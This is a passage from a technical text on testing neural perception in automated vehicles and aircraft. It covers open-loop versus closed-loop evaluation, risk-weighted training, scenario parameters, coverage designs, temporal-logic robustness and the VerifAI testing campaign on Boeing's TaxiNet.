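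They had also expected that adding up the error over several successive frames would improve the correlation, since a steady bias should cause more crashes than random noise. It did not, possibly because the images still come from the expert's path, however far the network would have drifted from it.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison under harder conditions. It tested 82 variants of TransFuser on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The networks controlled speed as well as steering. The study used CARLA's driving score instead of counting completed trips. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The table lists the correlations from both studies as absolute values.

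| Open-loop measure | With trips completed, Codevilla and colleagues | With driving score, Aich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared steering error | 0.39 | – |
| Mean absolute steering error | 0.61 | – |
| Quantised classification error | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | – | 0.69 |

The two measures that looked promising in 2018 did worse in the newer study, and the classification error lost most of its usefulness. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the earlier study left out the worse half of the networks and did not count traffic violations in its main measure. Even so, a measure that works only on short trips in a simple town cannot safely replace a closed-loop test.

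The uncertainty-weighted error is Aich and colleagues' own proposal. They run the network several times on each image with different parts of it randomly switched off. If the outputs vary widely, the network is uncertain about that image, and its error there counts more:

$$
\text{weighted error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\; L(a_i, \hat{a}_i)
$$

Here $u_i$ is the variance of the outputs for image $i$, $\gamma$ sets how strongly that variance counts, and $L$ is an ordinary error between the expert's action $a_i$ and the network's action $\hat{a}_i$. The final measure is a weighted sum of several such errors. Estimating the uncertainty with several separately trained networks raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.80. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers optimised the weights of the sum. They also tested the measure on small remote-controlled vehicles.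 In short scenes with traffic lights and moving obstacles, it predicted driving better than the older measures did. On longer outdoor routes, the plain absolute error correlated better with the driving score.

Correlations describe the general trend across many networks, but engineers with one network need to know whether a particular open-loop result will carry over to closed-loop testing. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was, by its own account, the first empirical comparison of offline (open-loop) and online (closed-loop) testing, and used images generated by a simulator. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) found that closed-loop tests revealed many safety violations that open-loop tests missed, but that large errors in open-loop tests always led to severe violations in closed-loop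 tests.

The second half of this result seems to conflict with the taxiing model, in which a 3 m error in a single frame is harmless. The two are compatible if large errors in driving networks usually last for many frames. The finding comes from one case study of driving systems, so "always" may not hold for a system that reacts more slowly or filters its estimates. Still, it suggests that open-loop tests give good grounds for rejecting a network that does badly but only weak grounds for accepting one that does well.

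### When an open-loop test is the right tool

Engineers therefore save simulator time by using open-loop tests to reject bad networks first. Open-loop tests are also better for checking how a network handles a particular kind of image. To find out whether a network can read worn runway markings, for example, engineers can photograph worn markings and measure the network's error, without relying on a simulator to draw them correctly. If the network always gives the same output for the same image, a change in its score after a software update comes from the update rather than from variation between simulator runs.

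Many testers use both online and offline testing. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who test automated driving systems, 59 of them from research institutes. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 74% said they did online testing and 55% offline testing. Offline testing was more popular among industry practitioners, and online testing among researchers. Professionals interviewed for the study said they need online tests to evaluate how the whole system behaves in real time, and use offline tests for controlled, reproducible experiments.

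Despite the preference in industry, companies do not rely on recorded images alone. About 53% of the practitioners focused on real-world testing, while 62% of the researchers used simulation platforms. Liao and colleagues attribute this difference to the cost and risk of real-world tests. Their survey gives only a rough picture of the field. They found participants through their own contacts and through email addresses on the code-sharing site GitHub. They sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses, kept 90 of those, and added 10 from a pilot round.

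### Scoring errors by their effect on safety

If errors of the same size can have such different effects, engineers can train a network to avoid the dangerous ones. Replacing all of a network's estimates with the ground truth, as Fremont and colleagues did with TaxiNet, shows the combined effect of its errors but not which errors matter. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) calculates the effect of each possible error in each state. It replaces the images and the network with a simple random model of the errors. In state $s$, the model draws an error $e$, the controller acts on the false state $s + e$, and the vehicle moves to its next state. Each state has a cost that reflects how dangerous it is.

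Let $Z(s,e)$ be the total future cost if the network makes error $e$ now and random errors from then on, with later costs counting for less. This total is itself random. The risk function is its average over the worst outcomes, a measure known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$
\rho_\alpha(s,e) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[Z(s,e)\big]
$$

$\alpha$ sets how cautious the measure is. At $\alpha = 0$, the measure is the average over all outcomes. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it is the average over the worst tenth, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, it approaches the single worst outcome. A cautious setting is useful because the finished network's errors will not exactly follow the random model. To compute the function, Corso and colleagues divide the states and errors into a grid and calculate the distribution of future costs for each combination.

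They use the function in two ways. One is to add it to the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$
L_R(s,\hat{s}) = L(s,\hat{s}) + \lambda\,\rho_\alpha(s,\hat{s}-s)
$$

The first term penalises errors by size and the second by risk, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. In the taxiing model, if the aircraft is 2 m from the centreline, estimates of 0.5 m and 3.5 m are both wrong by 1.5 m. The 0.5 m estimate makes the controller steer back too weakly, and the 3.5 m estimate makes it steer back too strongly. An ordinary loss penalises both errors equally, but the second term can add a larger penalty for whichever is more dangerous in that state.

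The other use is to decide which training images to collect. Corso and colleagues give each state a weight equal to the difference between the risk of the worst possible error and the risk of no error:

$$
w_\alpha(s) = \max_e \rho_\alpha(s,e) - \rho_\alpha(s,0)
$$

A state has a high weight if a good estimate there can prevent a failure. The weight is low if the vehicle would be safe regardless of the estimate, or would fail regardless of it, so more images of such states would do little to improve safety.

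Corso and colleagues first tried both methods on a simulated pendulum that a controller balances upright using camera images. Each run lasted at most 500 steps. With 10,000 training images, the new loss raised the average time before the pendulum tipped too far from 234 steps to 492. In a separate test with 50 training images, choosing the images by weight raised the average from 152 steps to the full 500.

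Their main experiment concerned a camera system that detects other aircraft so that an automatic controller can climb or descend to avoid them. The only error they considered was a missed aircraft, and the weight was highest when there was just enough time to avoid a collision. They trained detectors on simulated images and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters, each of which would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft changed course. They counted a near mid-air collision when the two aircraft were within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically of each other. Compared with ordinary training, the new loss alone brought a slight improvement, choosing the training images by weight reduced near mid-air collisions by 33%, and both methods together reduced them by 37%.

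Most of the gain thus came from the choice of images, which engineers can change without altering how the network learns. However, the result rests on a narrow scenario in which both aircraft flew in straight lines until the controller intervened, and the system obtained the other aircraft's remaining data by radio once the camera had detected it. Corso and colleagues ignored false alarms because these did not affect the collision risk in their set-up, but with several aircraft nearby, an unnecessary climb could create a new conflict. The method also assumes that each estimate depends only on the current state, which excludes systems that combine estimates over time. If the controller changes, the risk function has to be recalculated. Corso and colleagues stress that their method does not guarantee safety and that the resulting networks still need separate testing.

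AVOIDDS, a public benchmark that Smyers, Katz and colleagues released in 2023, lets engineers evaluate any detector on the same task in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. It contains 72,000 labelled, photorealistic images of other aircraft in varied light, weather, relative positions and places. Engineers can use these images in open-loop tests to measure how a detector's accuracy changes across these conditions. The benchmark also includes a closed-loop simulator that connects the detector to a collision avoidance system and simulates encounters with other aircraft, so engineers can also compare detectors by the collisions they help to avoid.

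## Which scenario parameters are varied

A closed-loop test can reveal a dangerous error only if it includes the conditions that cause the error. Engineers create these conditions by setting scenario parameters, such as the time of day, the amount of rain or the speed of another car. They choose which parameters to vary, over what range, and how often each value should occur.

### From an ODD to a list of parameters

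An ODD may start as a short description, such as taxiing in daylight on a marked runway, but a simulator needs numbers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) turns the description into a table. Each row lists one attribute, its values and their unit, and whether those values are inside or outside the ODD. The rows fall into three groups, which are scenery (such as the type of airspace), environment (such as weather and radio links) and dynamic elements (the aircraft itself and any others nearby).

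One example is PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of possible collisions and uses neural networks to store a large table of advice in less memory. Its operational design domain (ODD) includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots, and climbs or descents of up to 5,000 feet per minute, but excludes all adverse weather.

Some attributes need converting before they can serve as parameters. The PYCASX network for vertical advice uses the difference in altitude between two aircraft, so Werner and colleagues replace altitude with this difference. They calculate its limit from the highest vertical speed and the longest warning time. For example, if both aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute and the longest warning time is 40 seconds, aircraft up to about 6,700 feet apart in altitude could meet. For a camera-based system, engineers would have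 to convert "fog" into a visibility in metres, and then into the simulator's fog setting.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term operational design domain (ODD) only for the learned component's operating conditions and calls those of the whole system its operational domain. The ODD usually needs parameters that the operational domain lacks, such as the camera's position, resolution and noise. Its ranges may also be wider than the operational domain's, because training on more varied data can make a network more stable.

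Simulation can also help set the limits. In *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing*, Jia (2023) built a simulation framework for a landing system with a neural estimator, partly to find the conditions in which the system is safe.

### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario lists the parameters with their ranges, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value so a simulator can run it. The table shows a cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the automated vehicle's lane just ahead of it. The numbers are illustrative.

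| Level | Description of the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower vehicle moves from the next lane into the automated vehicle's lane |
| Logical | Speed difference 10–60 km/h; time to collision 0.3–4 s; sideways speed 0.5–2 m/s; car, motorcycle or bicycle |
| Concrete | Speed difference 40 km/h; time to collision 1.2 s; sideways speed 1 m/s; motorcycle |

The time to collision is the distance between the vehicles divided by the speed difference. The European Commission makes a cut-in test part of the approval of fully automated vehicles. Testers must vary:

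- the time to collision, the distance and the speed difference;
- whether the other vehicle keeps a constant speed, accelerates or brakes;
- its sideways speed and sideways acceleration;
- its type: a car, a powered two-wheeler or a bicycle.

The three quantities in the first item depend on one another. At a speed difference of 40 km/h and a time to collision of 1.2 s, the distance has to be 13.3 m. A program that drew all three at random would produce contradictory scenarios.

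The regulation also sets the shortest time to collision at which the vehicle must still avoid a crash. It counts from the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 cm inside the lane. The following formula reproduces the regulation's table of limits:

$$
\mathrm{TTC}_{\min} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}
$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed difference, $\beta$ the maximum deceleration, $\rho$ the delay before emergency braking begins, and $\tau$ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose occupants all wear seat belts, the regulation assumes $\beta$ = 6 m/s², $\rho$ = 0.1 s and $\tau$ = 0.3 s. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the limit is therefore 0.93 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.18 s. The vehicle in the concrete scenario above has to avoid the motorcycle, but with 0.1 s less, a collision might be allowed. If passengers are standing, the assumed deceleration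 is 2.4 m/s² and the limit rises to 2.47 s. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before the cut-in.

The tests must include cut-ins on both sides of the limit. Values just above it are especially useful because a late or inaccurate perception estimate is then most likely to cause a crash that the vehicle should have avoided. The limit applies in all environmental conditions, so engineers also have to combine the cut-in with different light and weather. The European Commission's 2026 amendment removed the limit for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, so the vehicle must avoid every collision with a road user that cuts in.

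### Parameters for road vehicles

The cut-in is one of many scenarios in the regulation. The table groups the quantities that the regulation's tests and list of ODD conditions cover.

| Group | Parameters | Examples from the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout | Type of junction, curvature, number of lanes, markings, slope | T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts, with and without traffic lights |
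| Other road users | Type, speed, position, timing | Pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, vehicle ahead braking at 6 m/s² or more |
| Objects on the road | Type, size, position | Dustbin or fallen bicycle, which the vehicle must avoid; small branch, which it may drive over |
| Light and weather | Time of day, light intensity, rain, snow, fog | Any conditions within the vehicle's ODD |
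| Sensor faults | Missing or wrong sensor data | No fixed values, but the perception system must be adequately robust |

Timing needs particular care. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h crosses a 3.5 m wide lane in about 2.5 seconds. If a program started the pedestrian at a random moment within a minute, only about one run in 24 would have the pedestrian in the car's lane when the car arrived. Engineers can avoid wasting the other runs by starting the pedestrian when the car reaches a chosen distance from the crossing point.

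Unlike the other groups, sensor faults leave the simulated world unchanged. The harness can create them by altering the image after the simulator renders it, for example by repeating an old frame or blacking out part of the picture.

### Parameters for aircraft

The parameters varied for an aircraft depend mainly on its task. The table compares Boeing's taxiing system, the collision avoidance system PYCASX and a landing system from the University of Michigan described in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023).

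| Task | Varied, with range | Fixed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, Fremont and colleagues | Distance along the runway 0–2,000 m; sideways offset up to 8 m; heading up to 30° off; six cloud types; rain 0 or 25–100%; time 6 a.m.–6 p.m. | One runway |
| Landing, Shoouri and colleagues | Sideways and vertical offset from the glide path, up to 10 m each | One runway, no wind, no reported changes in light or weather |
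| Detect-and-avoid, Werner and colleagues | Position, altitude, speed, climb or descent and heading of both aircraft | Adverse weather, terrain and buildings |

In the X-Plane simulator, the landing system flies a Beechcraft Baron 58, a small twin-engine aircraft, towards a runway at Ann Arbor airport. A neural network finds the runway in the camera image, and conventional algorithms then calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft should descend at an angle of 3 degrees, along a line called the glide path.

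Shoouri and colleagues started the aircraft at 441 points around this line, in a grid of 21 sideways by 21 vertical offsets. They compared landings that used ground truth with landings that used the camera, and checked requirements on the aircraft's speed and position during the final 800 m.

| Source of the position estimates | Acceptable sideways offset | Acceptable vertical offset |
|---|---|---|
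| Ground truth | −6 to 7 m | −9 to 8 m |
| Camera | −4 to 6 m | −7 to 6 m |

If both sets of acceptable offsets are treated as rectangles, errors in the camera's estimates shrink the safe area by about 40%, from 221 to 130 m². With the camera, passing and failing starts were also mixed together near the edge of this area, so a single successful landing there is weak evidence that nearby starts are safe.

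The study also shows that the values engineers set may change before the test begins. X-Plane could not start the aircraft with arbitrary velocities, so the researchers placed it 2,000 m from the runway and let it settle into its descent before camera-based control began at 800 m. By then the controller had changed some of the offsets. The table gives the ranges of the actual offsets at 800 m.

Wind is the most serious omission. Large sideways offsets tended to make the aircraft exceed its limit on sideways speed, and a crosswind could also push it closer to that limit.

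In detect-and-avoid tests, the important parameters describe the geometry of an encounter. If a program chose the paths of two aircraft independently in a large airspace, they would rarely come close to each other. Engineers can instead choose where the aircraft should meet and calculate backwards. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the starting positions of the aircraft under test and the other aircraft, $v_1$ and $v_2$ their velocities, $T$ the time until they meet, and $m$ the distance and direction between them at that moment. The other aircraft then has to start at

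$$
p_2 = p_1 + v_1 T + m - v_2 T
$$

Two aircraft that fly straight towards each other at 60 m/s each and meet after 40 seconds start 4.8 km apart. Speed, direction and time until meeting are enough to test PYCASX, which receives the other aircraft's position by radio. Tests of a camera-based system also need to vary the light, weather and background, as the AVOIDDS images do.

### Scenic and the TaxiNet program

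A list of ranges does not specify which values may occur together or how often. Scenic, the language Fremont and colleagues used, lets engineers write this information as a short program. The program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each time it runs, it produces one concrete scenario. The position of the aircraft, for example, takes two lines:

```
rd  = (0, 2000)
ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ rd
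```

In the version of Scenic they used, a pair of numbers in brackets stands for a random value between them, with all values equally likely. The first line chooses a distance along the runway in metres. The second places the aircraft at that distance and up to 8 m to either side of the centreline. The full program for TaxiNet works as follows:

1. It chooses a time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with all times equally likely.
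2. With a probability of 2/3, it chooses dry weather and any of the six cloud types.
3. Otherwise, it chooses rain between 25% and 100% and a cloud type that can produce rain.
4. It places the aircraft on the runway with the two lines above.
5. It turns the aircraft up to 30 degrees away from the direction of the centreline.

Steps 2 and 3 are linked because rain can't fall from a clear sky. The TaxiNet program first chooses whether it rains and then picks a suitable cloud type, which keeps rainy scenes at the intended 33% of the total. The program could instead choose rain and clouds independently and use a constraint, which makes Scenic redraw the entire scene whenever the combination is impossible. But if three of the six cloud types allowed rain, for example, Scenic would discard half of the rainy scenes and none of the dry ones, and the rainy share would fall to 20%.

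Some combinations of starting position and heading also make failure unavoidable. In the taxiing model of Katz and colleagues, an aircraft that starts 8 m from the centreline and points 30 degrees outwards leaves the runway even with perfect estimates. The run would count as a failure, though no neural estimator could have prevented it. Fremont and colleagues chose their ranges so that their aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds.

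They also extended Scenic so that a search algorithm can choose some of the parameters while the program draws the others at random.

### Where the distributions come from

The simplest distribution gives every value in a range the same probability, as the TaxiNet program does for time and position. This helps find failures because unusual conditions occur in many runs. But the share of runs that fail can differ from the failure rate in service. Suppose a system fails in 10% of dry runs and 40% of rainy ones. If a third of the runs are rainy, it fails in 20% of all runs. At an airport where it rains 5% of the time, its failure rate would be 11.5%.

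Estimating a realistic rate requires records of actual conditions. Engineers could draw a random hour from an airport's weather records and use its rain, clouds and time of day together to preserve the correlations between them. They would still need to convert units, since weather stations measure rain in millimetres and X-Plane uses a percentage. For road vehicles, the European Commission requires manufacturers to support their assumptions about parameter values with evidence, such as data collection campaigns, accident data and studies of realistic driving.

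Records contain few rare events and none that have never happened. The regulation therefore states that parameters for critical scenarios should cover all reasonably foreseeable values, even those absent from existing databases. Engineers have to rely on expert judgement for these absent values. Fremont and colleagues also used judgement when they chose 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. to approximate daylight hours in the TaxiNet program. TaxiNet consistently failed to track the centreline in the dim light of early morning, so starting the range later would have made the system look better.

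Werner and colleagues add a distribution column to the table for the learned component. They explain that a statistical claim about a network's performance on new data is valid only if those data come from the same distribution as the data used to develop the network. A network that learned mostly from clear days may do worse in a rainy season, even if the rainfall stays within the ODD's range.

### How much of the range the tests cover

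The most thorough way to cover a set of ranges is a full grid, which combines every value of each parameter with every value of the others. The number of runs is the product of the numbers of values, so it grows very quickly. A moderately fine grid for TaxiNet might look like this:

| Parameter | Step | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 30 minutes | 25 |
| Distance along the runway | 100 m | 21 |
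| Sideways offset | 1 m | 17 |
| Heading | 5 degrees | 13 |
| Cloud type | – | 6 |
| Rain | 25 percentage points | 5 |

A full grid over the six parameters would require 3,480,750 runs, including some with impossible combinations of rain and cloud. At 30 seconds each, the runs would take 3.3 years of simulated time. Adding a seventh parameter with ten values would raise this to 33 years. The landing study could use a full grid because it varied only two parameters.

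A coarser grid saves time but can miss failures. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet steered the aircraft off the runway when the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it, where another runway crosses. A grid with 400 m steps would have tested starts at 1,200 m and 1,600 m and missed the failure.

Combinatorial designs reduce the number of runs by covering all combinations of a few parameters at a time. In a pairwise design, every value of each parameter occurs at least once with every value of each other parameter. For the grid above, this takes at least 525 runs, the product of the two largest numbers of values. One of TaxiNet's problems depended on two parameters, since it did badly on clear afternoons. A pairwise design could miss a failure that also required a certain heading. Covering all combinations of three parameters would take at least 8,925 runs.

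Varying one parameter at a time covers even less. In a separate experiment, Shoouri and colleagues added noise to eight of the landing system's readings, one at a time, with at most five samples per noise level. This gives a rough idea of how accurate each reading must be but cannot reveal failures that occur only when two readings are wrong together.

Low-discrepancy designs spread a limited number of runs evenly over the whole range. Fremont and colleagues used one such design, the Halton sequence, to examine the effect of time of day under a clear sky. For a single parameter, the sequence can start at the middle of the range and then fill the largest remaining gaps. Between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., it gives 12:00, 9:00, 15:00, 7:30, 13:30, 10:30, 16:30 and so on. Any 16 consecutive values include one in each 45-minute slot of the day. Sixteen random times would leave almost six of these slots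 empty on average.

Covering the parameter ranges evenly may also help in training. Fremont and colleagues trained one new network on images of randomly drawn scenes and another on images of scenes chosen with a Halton sequence. The first left the runway in 3.9% of runs and the second in 0.6%, although they met the tracking requirement about equally often. Because only one network of each kind was trained, some of this difference may be due to chance.

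### What the parameters leave out

Engineers can cover the parameters evenly and still cover the images unevenly. An image for the full-size TaxiNet network consists of 216,000 numbers, but the program that creates the scenes varies only six parameters. Every run shows the same runway with the same paint and surface. Equal steps in a parameter can also change the image by very different amounts. For example, the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Under heavy cloud, the shadow is much fainter, so the same change in time has less effect.

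Fremont and colleagues found the shadow and runway crossing problems although neither the shadow nor the crossing was a parameter in the TaxiNet program. The time of day happened to move the shadow, and the starting distance happened to bring the aircraft to the crossing. On a runway without a crossing, the same program would have missed the crossing problem. Factors that do not depend on any listed parameter stay the same in every run. Werner and colleagues treat an attribute missing from an ODD table as an assumption that the attribute does not affect the system, and they require developers to check this assumption.

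Engineers can check whether a factor matters by varying it temporarily. Fremont and colleagues first varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, which they drew with their own X-Plane plugin. They found that the mark had a negligible effect and removed these parameters, which made the search smaller. The finding applies only to the network they tested, and a network trained on different images might react to tyre marks.

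The simulator also limits which parameters can be varied. The TaxiNet program did not test light rain because X-Plane did not seem to render it. Engineers would need another simulator or real images to test the effect of light rain, since more runs or a better sampling method would not help.

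## What a simulated run records and how the records are used

The execution trace is the time-stamped log of a simulated run. If the aircraft leaves the runway, the trace contains the data engineers need to find when the trouble began and which part of the system was at fault. Engineers also use traces from many runs to retrain the network, model its errors and build programs that warn of failures during operation.

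### What an execution trace holds

The table shows one tick of an invented trace, using the taxiing model of Katz and colleagues.

| Entry | Value at this tick | Where it would come from on a real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12.4 s | Onboard clock |
| Scenario parameters | 2 p.m., no clouds, no rain | Weather reports and test notes |
| True state | 2.0 m from the centreline, pointing 4.0° outwards | Measuring instruments, with errors |
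| Image | 8 by 16 greyscale pixels | Camera |
| Estimate | 1.2 m and 3.0° | Network |
| Steering angle | −2.2° | Controller |

From this row, engineers can calculate that the estimates were 0.8 m and 1.0 degrees too small. They can also put the true state into the control law, which gives a steering angle of −3.2 degrees. The network's errors therefore reduced the aircraft's steering correction by about a third at this tick.

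Images take up nearly all of the storage. Each image for the full-size TaxiNet network has 216,000 values, stored at one byte each. At ten images per second, a 30-second run produces 65 MB of images, and 4,000 runs produce about 260 GB. The other entries for a run take up about 15 kB. Engineers can save only these entries and render the images again later, if the simulator draws the same picture from the same entries each time.

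In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) separate the data in a trace by origin. They tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. From the simulator, they saved the position, heading, velocity and acceleration of every vehicle and pedestrian. From Apollo, they saved the messages that its modules send each other, such as detected obstacles, predicted movements, the planned path and control commands. The separation matters if the traces are used to develop software for a real car, because that software will have Apollo's messages but not the simulator's exact positions.

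### What simulation adds to a real drive or flight

A real vehicle can also log its images, estimates and commands, but its true state is much harder to obtain. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) used four infrared cameras to locate reflective markers, 100 times per second, on a car small enough to drive around a 6 by 6 m room. Covering a 2,000 m runway this way would be far more expensive. Satellite navigation is an alternative, but its errors would look like errors of the network.

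Simulation also lets engineers repeat a run with a single change, if the simulator is repeatable enough. They can check its repeatability from the traces. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* recommends running the same test several times, calculating how far each vehicle's and pedestrian's path differs between runs, and looking at the largest deviation at any time. Engineers can then restrict possible sources of variation until this deviation is small enough for their purpose.

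### Judging a trace with temporal logic

To check thousands of traces automatically, a program needs an exact specification. Engineers often write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. Fremont and colleagues used Metric Temporal Logic, which can express time limits. The taxiing task needs two of its operators:

- "always", written $\square$, means that a condition holds at every moment from now on;
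- "eventually", written $\lozenge$, means that a condition holds at some moment from now on. With a time limit, as in $\lozenge_{[0,10]}$, that moment has to come within the next ten seconds.

With $y$ for the crosstrack error in metres, Boeing's requirement is

$$
\square\,(|y| \le 1.5)
$$

An aircraft that starts 8 m from the centreline violates this formula immediately, however well it steers. For such runs, Fremont and colleagues used a weaker formula:

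$$
\lozenge_{[0,10]}\,\square\,(|y| \le 1.5)
$$

The aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first ten seconds and then stay there until the run ends.

The order of the operators matters. The reverse order, $\square\,\lozenge_{[0,10]}$, would only require the aircraft to return to within 1.5 m of the centreline in at most ten seconds each time it strays farther. An aircraft that swings 2 m to either side of the centreline every 25 seconds would meet this requirement without ever settling, because it is never more than 1.5 m away for longer than six seconds at a time.

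A formula gives a verdict of true or false. The robustness value adds by how much. For the condition $|y| \le 1.5$ at a single moment, it is the margin $1.5 - |y|$, which is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. "Always" takes the smallest margin, since one bad moment is enough to violate the requirement. "Eventually" takes the largest value, since one good moment is enough to satisfy it. For the ten-second requirement, the robustness value $\rho$ is therefore

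$$
\rho = \max_{0 \le t \le 10}\;\min_{t' \ge t}\,\big(1.5 - |y_{t'}|\big)
$$

The table applies this to an invented 16-second trace with one entry every two seconds.

| Time | Distance from the centreline | Margin | Smallest margin from this time on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.0 m | −3.5 m | −3.5 m |
| 2 s | 3.6 m | −2.1 m | −2.1 m |
| 4 s | 2.2 m | −0.7 m | −0.7 m |
| 6 s | 1.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
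| 8 s | 0.7 m | 0.8 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 s | 0.9 m | 0.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 12 s | 1.1 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 14 s | 0.8 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
| 16 s | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |

The largest value in the last column between 0 and 10 s is 0.4 m, so the run meets the requirement with 0.4 m to spare. If the aircraft had been 1.7 m from the centreline at 12 s, the robustness value would have been −0.2 m and the run would have failed. A failure by 0.2 m and one by 30 m get the same verdict, but engineers can use the robustness values to decide which to investigate first. An automatic search can also use the values to look for conditions in which the system barely passes.

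The last column never decreases, so its largest value in the first 10 seconds is always the one at 10 seconds. The robustness value is therefore the smallest margin from 10 seconds onwards. Earlier margins don't affect it, even if the aircraft left the runway and came back. This is a good reason to count runway departures separately, as Fremont and colleagues did.

If a specification combines several requirements with "and", its robustness value is the smallest of the individual requirements' values. This can mislead when the units differ. For example, Păsăreanu and colleagues used limits of 8 m from the centreline and 35 degrees of heading error. An aircraft 5 m from the centreline with a heading error of 31.5 degrees has margins of 3 m and 3.5 degrees, so its position seems more critical. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 38% for position and 10% for heading, which correctly shows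 that the heading is much closer to a violation.

The calculation also covers only the logged moments, so a brief violation could fall between two entries. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and pointing 30 degrees away from the centreline moves 2.5 m sideways between entries if the log has one entry per second, but only 25 cm if it has ten.

### The VerifAI campaign on TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues applied this method to TaxiNet with the toolkit VerifAI. Boeing gave the testers at Berkeley a trained network but did not tell them which images it had learned from, so they did not know in advance where it might be weak. After drawing their first conclusions, they received the training details, trained their own version and repeated the experiments. The two versions behaved similarly, and the published figures come from the repeated experiments.

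VerifAI randomly sampled the conditions for more than 4,000 runs from the Scenic program. TaxiNet met the ten-second requirement in 55.2% of the runs and violated it in the other 1,800 or so. The aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1% of the runs, or about 360.

When VerifAI finds a violation, it returns a simulation trace that shows how it happened, according to *VERIFAI* (2019), the toolkit's own paper. For the TaxiNet campaign, it also built a table listing each run's conditions and robustness value. VerifAI can search such a table for patterns automatically, but with only six parameters, Fremont and colleagues found it easier to plot robustness against one parameter at a time and look at the median.

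The plot for time of day showed that TaxiNet passed almost every run in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning. The plot for distance along the runway was nearly flat except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the median robustness value fell to about −30 m, meaning that the typical aircraft starting there ended up more than 30 m from the centreline. The airport map showed that another runway crosses at about 1,450 m, and in the images from these runs, the intersection hid both the centreline and the edge markings.

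The effect of clouds was harder to understand. TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky at 8 a.m., but the reverse was true at 2 p.m. The poor performance on a clear afternoon was surprising because the runway was bright and easy to see. Brightness could not be the cause, since TaxiNet did very well at noon. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed the aircraft's shadow, which crosses the picture in the afternoon and is much fainter under clouds.

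To test whether the shadow was the cause, they ran a new series with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, varying only the time of day. They then repeated the series with shadows switched off in X-Plane. The robustness value fluctuated strongly during the afternoon when shadows were on, and the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the other two problems. The explanations for those, dim early-morning light and hidden markings at the crossing, are plausible but are based on the plots, the images and the map. An equivalent experiment would be to brighten the morning scene without moving the sun, or to paint an unbroken centreline across the crossing.

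### Finding the faulty part by substitution

The specification applies to the whole system, so either the network or the controller could have caused a violation. Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the ground truth in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the specification every time, so the researchers concluded that wrong estimates from the network had caused all the failures.

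The conclusion depends on the choice of scenarios, which excluded starts from which the aircraft could not have reached the centreline in time even with perfect estimates. The test also doesn't show that the controller is the best one for this network. A controller that averages several estimates before steering, for example, might have tolerated some of the same errors.

Engineers can narrow a fault further by replacing one estimate at a time with its true value. If a failed run succeeds with the true heading but not with the true crosstrack error, the heading output is the one to improve. If either replacement alone makes the run succeed, the two errors together caused the failure. The test has to be closed-loop because, after the first corrected command, the aircraft's camera captures different images from those in the original trace.

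### Retraining on simulated images

Since the network was at fault, Fremont and colleagues trained new versions. X-Plane supplied the images and their exact crosstrack and heading errors, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The researchers used the same number of images and the same training settings as for the original network. Any improvement therefore had to come from the choice of images or from chance.

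They trained three networks from scratch:

- The generic network learned from scenes drawn at random from the same Scenic program as the tests, with one image per scene.
- The Halton network learned from scenes that the Halton sequence spread evenly over the same ranges.
- The specialised network learned from extra images of two weak spots, the crossing and the first 400 m of the runway. The share of scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 m rose from 20% to 50%, and the share in the first 400 m from 20% to 35%.

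| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | 83% | 0.6% |
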